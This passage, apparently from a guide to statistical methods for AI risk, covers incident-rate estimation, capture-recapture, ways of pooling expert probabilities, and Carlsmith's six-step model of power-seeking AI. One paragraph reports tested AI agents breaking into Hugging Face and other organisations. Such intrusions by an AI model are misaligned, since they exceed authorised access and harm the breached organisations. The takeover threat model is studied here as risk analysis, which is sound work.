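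A record with no events puts an upper limit on the plausible rate. If events happen once a year on average, the chance of three years without one is e^(−3), or 5%, so rates much higher than one a year are implausible. But the record hardly distinguishes between lower rates, because the chance of three years without an event is 74% if the rate is one in ten years and 99.7% if it is one in a thousand years.

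Incomplete reporting makes the estimate depend more on the prior. If a database records only a fifth of events, three years of records contain as much information as 0.6 years of complete ones. The estimate from the flat prior rises to 1.67 events a year and the one from Gamma(0.1, 1) rises to 0.063. The first is about 27 times the second, double the ratio under complete reporting.

### One cause, many incidents

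AI incidents often violate the Poisson model's assumption of independence, because one faulty system can harm many users in the same way. The AI Incident Database introduced "variants" for this reason. A variant is a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm.

As with grouped benchmark questions, clustering makes the usual intervals too narrow. For 100 independent events, the standard deviation is √100, or 10, and the 95% interval is about ±20. If 20 independent causes produced five events each, the number of causes has a standard deviation of √20, or 4.5. Each cause adds five events, so the total has a standard deviation of 22 and an interval of about ±44. In general, the variance grows by this factor, where m is the number of events from each cause:

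Σm²/Σm

The factor is 5 in this example. It would be 4.8 if 80 causes produced one event each and a single cause produced the other 20, so one large cluster can raise the factor about as much as many small ones.

Two cases from July 2026 show how much an incident count depends on what is counted. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

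Counting by organisation breached gives OpenAI one incident and Anthropic three, though Anthropic also has one if misconfigured testing counts as a single cause. Counting by agent gives about 700 for OpenAI's case alone. The 15 systems in Anthropic's case are a different unit, so they can't be added to that total. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a coordinated campaign as one incident, but generally prefer separate incidents when distinct victims are well documented. They also allow both kinds of record to coexist. Under these rules, Anthropic's disclosure could become one, three or four records.

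The choice of what to count can matter even more when one record summarises a widespread problem. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 records of harmful chatbot responses about self-harm in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they counted the harmful conversations described in those records, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two records about whole platforms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a study of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable.

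When estimating how often something goes wrong, it is usually better to count causes than individual harms, because separate causes are closer to independent. Analysts can then estimate how much harm each cause produces in a separate model. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) similarly estimates both the number of incidents, including unreported ones, and the total number of deaths.

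### Estimating what is missing

One way to estimate unreported incidents is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. If list A has n₁ incidents, list B has n₂ and m appear on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂/m

The reasoning is that list B should contain the same share of list A's incidents as it does of all incidents. This holds only if both lists cover the same fixed set of events, analysts recognise when two entries describe the same event, and being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other.

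News-based lists are unlikely to meet the last condition, because a famous incident tends to end up on both. In an invented example, 400 prominent incidents and 1,600 obscure ones take place:

| | True number | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 400 | 240 | 280 | 168 | 400 |
| Obscure | 1,600 | 80 | 160 | 8 | 1,600 |
| All together | 2,000 | 320 | 440 | 176 | 800 |

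The combined lists give an estimate of 800, less than half the true number. Splitting the incidents by prominence gives the correct total, but only because the two lists are independent within each group. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in Gaza, reviews more advanced ways of using characteristics like prominence.

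Statistical adjustments can't correct for missing reports if one list takes its entries from the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, dropped a planned capture-recapture estimate because the corpus already included the two lists intended as a check. The AIID and the AIM are separate, but Mengesha and colleagues think they probably draw on much the same news sources. That would make an estimate from them too low, though unrecognised matches between their entries would raise it.

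Mandatory reporting reduces underreporting directly, as with self-driving car crashes. The counts are complete only if companies detect and report every event the law covers, and analysts still have to remove duplicates. When a new reporting requirement takes effect, the share of incidents reported also rises suddenly, so counts from before and after aren't comparable.

Existing AI laws won't provide a general count of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the reports it calls for. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires the reports to be published. As of May 2026, the researchers knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

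Without better data, analysts can put bounds on the share of incidents that are reported. If the AIID recorded between 10% and 20% of incidents in each year, the true number was between 1,165 and 2,330 in 2024 and between 1,810 and 3,620 in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the true number might have fallen. A limit on how much the share changed is more informative. If the share rose or fell by no more than a quarter of its 2024 level, the true number grew by between 24% and 107%, whatever that level was.

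Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same principle when they argue that stable biases cancel out in comparisons between periods, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. But the AIM switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024, and according to the OECD's methodology page, earlier entries are still being re-sorted.

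## How does the method of pooling expert probabilities change the result?

Estimates of the most serious AI risks mostly come from experts, who rarely agree, so a panel's overall estimate depends on how the analyst pools their answers.

If five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%, common pooling rules give combined estimates from about 0.5% to 12.6%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right rule depends on what the experts' answers represent and how their evidence is related.

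### Five pooling rules

The arithmetic mean of the five answers is 12.6%. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is exactly right when each answer is the correct probability for a different case and only one case applies. For example, the experts might hold five rival theories of how advanced AI will behave, one of which is true. If each theory is equally likely, each answer contributes a fifth of its value to the mean, so the 50% answer contributes 10 of the 12.6 percentage points.

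The median of the five answers is 2%. People usually argue for the median because it is robust, meaning that two of the five answers could be typing errors or misreadings without moving it outside the range of the other three. Its drawback is that it would still be 2% whether the two highest answers were 3% and 4% or 90% and 99%.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps:

1. Convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and take the natural logarithm. The five log-odds are about −6.9, −4.6, −3.9, −2.2 and 0.
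2. Average them, which gives −3.5.
3. Convert the average back to odds (0.030) and then to a probability (2.9%).

On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as the step from 9% to 50%, since both multiply the odds by ten. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this rule as averaging the experts' evidence. The rule therefore assumes that an expert who answers 0.1% has much stronger evidence against a catastrophe than one who answers 1%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) advises using it only if extreme answers should be taken at face value.

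Extremising multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, an average of −3.5 becomes −5.3, and the pooled probability falls to 0.5%. The justification is that experts often know different things. If one expert knows that an AI system did well in safety tests and another knows that it will have no access to critical infrastructure, someone who knew both facts would be more confident than either expert.

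Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. In the best-known version, Roger Cooke's classical model, experts state a low, middle and high value for quantities that the analyst already knows. The true value should fall below an expert's low value 5% of the time and above the high value another 5%. The analyst scores how well each expert's record fits those percentages and how narrow the ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to set the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The pooled result is a weighted arithmetic mean. If the expert who answered 50% failed the test and the others did equally well, the result would be 3.3%. If that expert earned half the total weight, the result would be 27%. This method assumes that accuracy on the test questions carries over to the question of interest.

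Changing one answer shows which experts each rule depends on:

| Pooling rule | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 50% becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Extremised by 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.06% | 1.0% |

When most estimates are small, the arithmetic mean depends mainly on the experts who give the highest probabilities, while a single expert who gives an extremely low one can greatly reduce the geometric mean of odds. Few people have much practice in telling a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, so a far lower estimate may not reflect much stronger evidence. This is a good reason to be wary of the geometric mean of odds for very rare events, even though it often does well on ordinary questions.

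### Away from what?

Extremising moves the pooled probability away from 50%, but the experts' evidence may point the other way. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both answer 10%. If they started from the same prior π, Tammet and colleagues give the correct combination as:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

where o₁ and o₂ are the odds that correspond to the two answers. If the experts started from 50%, both found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 1.2%. If they started from 1%, both found evidence for it. Each expert's evidence multiplied the odds by 11, so the two together multiply them by 121, and the combined probability is 55%.

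With five experts, the correction for the prior applies four times. If the evidence behind the original five answers were fully independent, the combined probability would be 0.3% for a shared prior of 5%, 12% for 2% and 69% for 1%. Experts on AI risk probably don't share a prior, and their evidence certainly overlaps, so none of these figures is a serious estimate. But they show that for rare events, extremising without knowing the prior can move the result in the wrong direction.

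The prior also matters when experts forecast quantities rather than probabilities. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that extremising can outperform simple averaging for such forecasts, and that how well an analyst can do depends on whether the prior is known.

### Shared errors

The design effect for grouped benchmark questions also applies to panels whose members tend to make the same errors. For 30 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the panel provides only as much information as about 3 independent experts (30/9.7).

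If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, recruiting more people of the same kind hardly helps, because even a very large group is equivalent to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent experts. Recruiting from different fields helps more. Five experts from each of two unrelated fields would be equivalent to about 4.5 independent experts if errors had a correlation of 0.3 within each field and none between fields.

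Analysts can measure this correlation only on questions whose outcomes are known. Some of these come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. Its participants were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions) and specialists in various risks. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by then. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and AI specialists 24.6%. Both groups had erred in the same direction, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

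No pooling rule corrects such an error, and extremising makes it worse. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. Extremising their forecast by raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would have reduced the probability to 0.4%.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, when experts hold different information, a small amount of extremising is more likely to improve an average of their forecasts than to worsen it. The proof assumes that every expert interprets their own information correctly, so it doesn't cover cases where experts share a mistake, like the one about AI progress.

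### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament brought together 169 people for four months, from June to October 2022. They forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams and could revise them. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
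| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, are the most widely quoted results. FRI focused on medians, and the answers were so lopsided that the mean would have depended on a few people. For example, if one of the 88 superforecasters had answered 10% for extinction by 2030 and the rest had answered 0.0001%, the mean would have been 0.11%, more than a thousand times the median. One of the tournament's researchers cautioned that even the standard deviation is somewhat misleading for answers this lopsided.

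An outside analyst later pooled all participants' answers about AI extinction by 2100 in three ways, after converting each answer to a yearly risk. The median was 0.013% a year, or about 1% over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. The arithmetic mean was 0.12% a year (about 9% over the period), and the geometric mean of odds was 0.0055% a year (about 0.4%). The highest yearly figure was 22 times the lowest. Averaging the original answers instead of the yearly risks would give a mean somewhat below 9%. The analyst had to leave out seven answers of exactly 0%, six of them from superforecasters, because including even one would have made the geometric mean of odds zero.

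The pooled result also depends on who participates. The 1% for all participants lies between the two groups' medians, and it would have been higher if FRI had invited fewer superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. A pooled figure for both groups would therefore describe a compromise that few participants had reached themselves.

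To identify good forecasters without waiting until 2100, FRI also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and scored them on accuracy, a method called reciprocal scoring. The top-scoring 20% of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top 20% of AI experts gave 0.24%. Weighting by this score would have cut the experts' estimate more than tenfold. But the top group of experts contained only five people, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts, so a good score may reflect familiarity with colleagues' opinions more than insight into AI.

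### MIT's panel on AI risk priorities

A much larger panel gave higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, which modellers of cyber risk also use. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before each new round. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

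For each risk they felt qualified to judge, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The researchers pooled the answers by taking the arithmetic mean. If governments and companies take no additional measures, the mean probability of catastrophic harm is:

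| Risk | Mean probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals are narrower than the spread of the experts' answers because they show only how much the mean might change with another sample of similar experts. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone answered about 21.5%, or from one in which three quarters answered 2% and a quarter answered 80%. The second panel's median would be 2%. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes, so the medians may well be lower than the means. Anyone can check this in the published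 data.

With more than two outcomes, the geometric rule combines the experts' probabilities for each outcome separately and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%, while the geometric rule gives 75%, 15% and 10%. The geometric rule would tend to lower the pooled probability of the catastrophic category in the MIT answers wherever some experts gave it almost nothing, and a single answer of zero would make that pooled probability zero.

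The panel's composition may also have raised the estimates. Some experts nominated themselves, and experts rated only the risks they considered part of their field, with 34 to 163 experts rating each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts selected this way may be unusually concerned. Showing experts the group's answers between rounds clears up misunderstandings but also makes the final answers less independent.

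MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and they warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. They didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. For 18 risks with a 10% probability each, that chance would be 85% if the catastrophes were independent and 10% if they always occurred together.

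MIT's 21.5% is about 60 times the tournament's 0.35% for AI experts, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The tournament's question required the deaths of about 800 million people, whereas a million deaths or a large financial loss was enough for MIT's. MIT's figure is also a mean, while the tournament's is a median.

### How the question is asked

Sometimes the wording of a question matters more than the pooling rule. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Any occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the pooled forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

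A second difference in wording had a smaller but still large effect. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's median answer was 20 years for a 50% chance. The second group's median probability was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years.

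Adamczewski reanalysed the survey to find out which choices of method mattered. Each respondent had supplied three points, such as the years by which they put the probability at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the original analysis fitted a gamma distribution to them. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it generally can't pass through all three points, and some of the fits were poor. In one case, a respondent's 90% probability became 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that match every point, and also tried several other families of distributions, but the pooled forecast barely changed.

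Switching from the mean to the median changed the result much more. For near years, most respondents give low probabilities and a few give high ones, so the mean is above the median. For distant years the pattern reverses, because a minority still considers full automation very unlikely. The mean forecast for occupations therefore doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski combined the two questions and used the median, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and recommends also showing the spread. For 2048, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 60%.

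The other rules weren't practical. So many respondents gave 0% or 100% that the geometric mean of odds couldn't be used on the raw answers. Adamczewski could make it usable by replacing extreme answers with a limit, but then the choice of limit largely determined the result. Raising all answers below 10% to 10% and lowering all answers above 90% to 90% brought the result close to the arithmetic mean. Averaging the years fails even more obviously. When respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000.

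People can leave out a condition in the question when they quote the result. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports a survey of its standing expert panel from April and May 2026. FRI asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most members will agree. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

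Multiplying by 80% gives a 40% probability of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' unconditional forecast reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058 rather than in 2050. This is approximate because the calculation multiplies medians from separate questions, and because the experts who doubted that AGI would arrive at all may also have given later dates.

The question is also about what panel members will agree on, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had already revised its report after critics pointed out that it had misinterpreted a similarly worded question, according to a discussion of FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results.

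### Which rule has the best record?

Pooling improves accuracy on questions with known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but it wasn't more accurate than extrapolating existing trends.

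Comparisons of pooling rules tend to favour averaging log-odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites two studies of real forecasts in which this method did very well. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

Which pooling method performs better depends partly on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes without limit, while the quadratic (Brier) score has a maximum penalty. In the example with five experts, the geometric mean of odds beats the experts' average logarithmic score by the same margin whether or not the catastrophe happens. The arithmetic mean does the same for the quadratic score. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* therefore recommends choosing the pooling method to suit the score. For a forecast of catastrophe, the choice of score depends on how bad it would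 be to have called the event nearly impossible if it then happened.

Tournament records are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Tournament questions resolve within months or a few years, and forecasters can learn from the results. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider tournaments a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. This problem affects performance weighting most. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so weighting participants by that accuracy would have had little systematic effect on the risk estimates.

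Rare events also provide little data for comparing pooling rules. If analysts pooled forecasts for many separate risks like the one in the example and none of the events happened, they would need about 28 risks to favour the geometric mean's 2.9% over the arithmetic mean's 12.6% by odds of 20 to 1, and about 124 to favour the extremised 0.5% over 2.9% by the same odds. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but they won't settle the disagreement about AI. If AI causes no catastrophe by then, the result will favour the superforecasters over the AI experts by a factor of only 1.003, because the superforecasters' median gave that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts' median gave it 99.65%.

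## Does uncertainty about each step raise or lower a multi-step risk estimate?

The panels in the previous section mostly judged the probability of a catastrophe as a whole. Other analysts break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply. In 2022, a health economist argued in an online essay that allowing for uncertainty in these probabilities lowers one such estimate from 18.7% to 1.6%. Most of that drop comes from switching to a different kind of average. The uncertainty leaves the mean risk unchanged if the steps' probabilities vary independently, and raises it if they tend to be high or low together.

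### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith divided the path to this outcome into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

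| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
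| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable, and by May 2022 his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes in the same direction compound quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. If all six were five percentage points lower, the product would be 3.0%, and if all were five points higher, it would be 8.4%.

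### A method from the Fermi paradox

The economist borrowed a method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply several factors, with a single best guess for each.

Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has intelligent life, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives an expected 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance that the galaxy has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy has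 no intelligent life 21% of the time.

The mean number of stars with life is still 100 in the second calculation, but the median is only about 9, because a few draws with very high products pull up the mean. The chance of an empty galaxy rises so much because it follows the curve e^(−N), where N is the expected number of stars with life. If N is equally likely to be 0 or 200, its mean is 100, but the galaxy is empty half the time. Replacing the 200 with a larger number would not bring that chance below half.

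Sandberg and colleagues then turned to the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilisation stays detectable. For each factor, they picked one published estimate at random, multiplied the seven and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below one, so someone who takes the published estimates seriously shouldn't be very surprised that we see no sign of other civilisations.

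### The same method with AI risk

The economist applied this method to Carlsmith's model in four steps:

1. Ask each respondent for the probability of each step.
2. For every step, pick one respondent's answer at random, regardless of whose answers were picked for the other steps.
3. Multiply the six answers.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times to get a distribution of risks.

The survey had 42 respondents from online forums whose readers are interested in AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as experts, some only marginally. Its questions differed slightly from Carlsmith's because the essay was an entry in a contest about a narrower risk. The questions assumed that someone builds AGI, set no deadline and excluded catastrophes that a person deliberately ordered. The economist changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because probabilities of 0% and 100% correspond to odds of zero and infinity.

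Multiplying one pooled probability per step gave 18.7%, which the economist treated as the estimate without uncertainty. The 5,000 simulated risks had an arithmetic mean of 9.65% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%. About half of them were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The economist concluded that we probably live in a world where this risk is low, and that people had overestimated it because they reason badly about chains of uncertain probabilities.

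The choice of average determined whether the estimate would count as a major change to the Future Fund, the grantmaker that ran the contest. The fund had put the risk at 15% and considered an estimate below 7% or above 35% a major change, so 1.6% would have qualified but 9.65% would not.

### Why spread lowers the median but not the mean

Let X and Y be the uncertain probabilities of two steps. If they are independent, the chance of any pair of values is the product of their separate chances, so the mean of the product is:

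E[XY] = Σ Σ x × y × P(x) × P(y) = (Σ x × P(x)) × (Σ y × P(y)) = E[X] × E[Y]

Each further step multiplies this result in the same way, so the mean of the product depends only on the mean of each step. Widening a step's range without changing its mean does not affect the mean of the product.

Suppose each of two steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 81% a quarter of the time. Its mean is 25%, the same as if both steps were known to have a probability of 50%. But the median is 9%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5%.

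Low values affect the median more than high values do because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. Lowering one step from 50% to 10% divides the product by five, while raising another from 50% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.8. The decrease is therefore larger than the increase on a logarithmic scale. This is why spread around a fixed mean always lowers the geometric mean and usually lowers the median.

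The gap between the mean and the median widens as steps are added. With six steps of this kind, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%. In one simulation out of 64, all six steps come out at 90%, which makes the risk 53%. That one case accounts for more than half of the mean. Low-risk results can therefore be common, as the economist found, even if the overall risk is much higher, because a minority of results contribute most of it.

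### Where the drop to 1.6% came from

The economist explained that the essay's 18.7% came from pooling the respondents' answers for each step with the geometric mean of odds, then multiplying the six pooled probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that the simulation's arithmetic mean should match the product of the steps' arithmetic means, so it could be calculated without a simulation. The economist did the calculation and got 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the simulation, and attributed the small difference to missing answers.

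The same answers therefore give 18.7% or 9.7% before any simulation, depending on how the analyst pools them. The geometric mean of odds gives the higher figure, with a typical step at 76% instead of 68%, because many of the answers were high and this rule gives extra weight to answers such as 99.9%. Once the steps are multiplied, most of the products are small, so the same rule gives extra weight to the tiny ones and lowers the result. Comparing 18.7% with 1.6% mixes these two opposite effects.

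Comparing figures is fairer when they use the same kind of average. In another reply, the economist multiplied each respondent's own six answers and then averaged the products, which keeps each person's answers together.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn independently for each step | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the estimate by 6 to 7.5. Switching from whole respondents to independent draws divides it by 1.4 to 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of average accounts for 75% to 85% of the drop from 17.3% to 1.6%, and the independent draws account for the rest. The respondents were equally uncertain in all four cells of the table.

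The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers. When a commenter asked what would happen without the extremes, the economist removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. The Future Fund would not have considered an estimate of that size a major change.

### When the steps depend on each other

Carlsmith's probabilities already allow for one kind of dependence, because each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But the analyst can also be wrong about several of these probabilities in the same direction. Someone who underestimates how capable AI will become may underestimate both the incentive to use it and the difficulty of stopping it. The mean of the product then includes an extra term, the covariance:

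E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

In the two-step example, each probability has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so the covariance is 16% times the correlation. Correlation can move the mean anywhere between 9% and 41%:

| Relation between the steps | Possible products | Mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Independent | 1%, 9% or 81% | 25% | 9% | 12.5% |
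| Always the same | 1% or 81% | 41% | 9% | 17% |

With six steps, the effect is much stronger. Full positive dependence raises the mean from 1.6% to 27%, because all six steps are then at 90% half of the time instead of one time in 64.

One commenter on the essay illustrated this with two people whose opinions deserve equal weight. One gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, which makes the overall risk one in a million. The other gives each step 99%, which makes the overall risk 94%. The average of their overall estimates is 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers step by step, the mean is only 2.6%, because most of the combinations it produces match neither person's view. The commenter argued that such people probably disagree about how the world works in general, so evidence that one of them is wrong about the first step should also reduce trust in that person's other answers.

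The survey shows a milder form of the same effect. Keeping each respondent's answers together gave a mean of 17.3%, well above the 9.7% that independence implies, so people who gave high answers on one step tended to do so on others. Missing answers and the small sample may account for part of the difference. Low answers were also clustered, as the 19 answers below 10% came from just ten of the 42 respondents, one of whom gave four. Because the simulation draws each answer independently, at least 37% of its chains contain an answer below 10%, compared with about 24% if it drew whole respondents. One such answer is enough to keep the whole product below 10%.

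The economist accepted that dependence between steps was the strongest objection to the method. But the correlations between steps in the survey were mostly modest, and the economist thought they might have lowered the result by about half, which mattered little for an estimate that was uncertain by a factor of ten. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that many simulated risks are low, but a weaker defence of the claim that the overall risk is low, because halving the mean is a large change for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

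Steps can also be negatively related, so that one is less likely when another is more likely. The economist gave the example of simulating a human brain, which might make AGI both more likely to be built and easier to give human values. Careful developers might also hold back any system that proves hard to control, making the next step less likely. Nobody has measured the net result of these effects. Keeping each person's answers together is the safer default unless an analyst has reason to think people's views on separate steps are unrelated. SaferAI keeps them together in its models of cyberattack risk. Sandberg and colleagues also drew their factors independently, but they tested two plausible sources of correlation and found only a modest effect.

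### Which average to bet on

Another commenter objected to the 1.6% with a thought experiment. A fair coin flip decides whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. Anyone betting before the first flip should give the second coin a 50% chance of heads, the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean gives about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, which don't add up to 100%.

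The economist had taken the geometric mean of the odds rather than averaging the probabilities. That gives 50% here only because 1% and 99% are equally far from 50%. The commenter therefore offered a second example, in which a player wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chance. The player's chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so the mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The bet earns $5 on average, but a player who believed the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

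The essay's own results also show this. In 7.6% of the simulations, the risk was above 35%. Even if the risk were zero in all the others, the overall risk would be at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, which is more than 1.6%.

For someone who believes the simulated distribution, the probability of catastrophe is therefore its arithmetic mean, 9.65%. This is the product of the step probabilities averaged over the possibilities, and if the steps are independent, spread around each step's mean doesn't change it. The Fermi paradox differs because the chance of an empty galaxy is a nonlinear function of the uncertain product, so spread changes the answer.

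The geometric mean of odds can still be used to pool experts' opinions, as the previous section described. The commenter suggested using it to combine the answers for each step, then expressing the remaining uncertainty as distributions and taking the arithmetic mean of the result. This approach is coherent, but the pooling would need its own justification. In this survey, the approach would start from the step probabilities that multiply to 18.7%, not those that give 9.7%.

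### Does the distribution matter more than the average?

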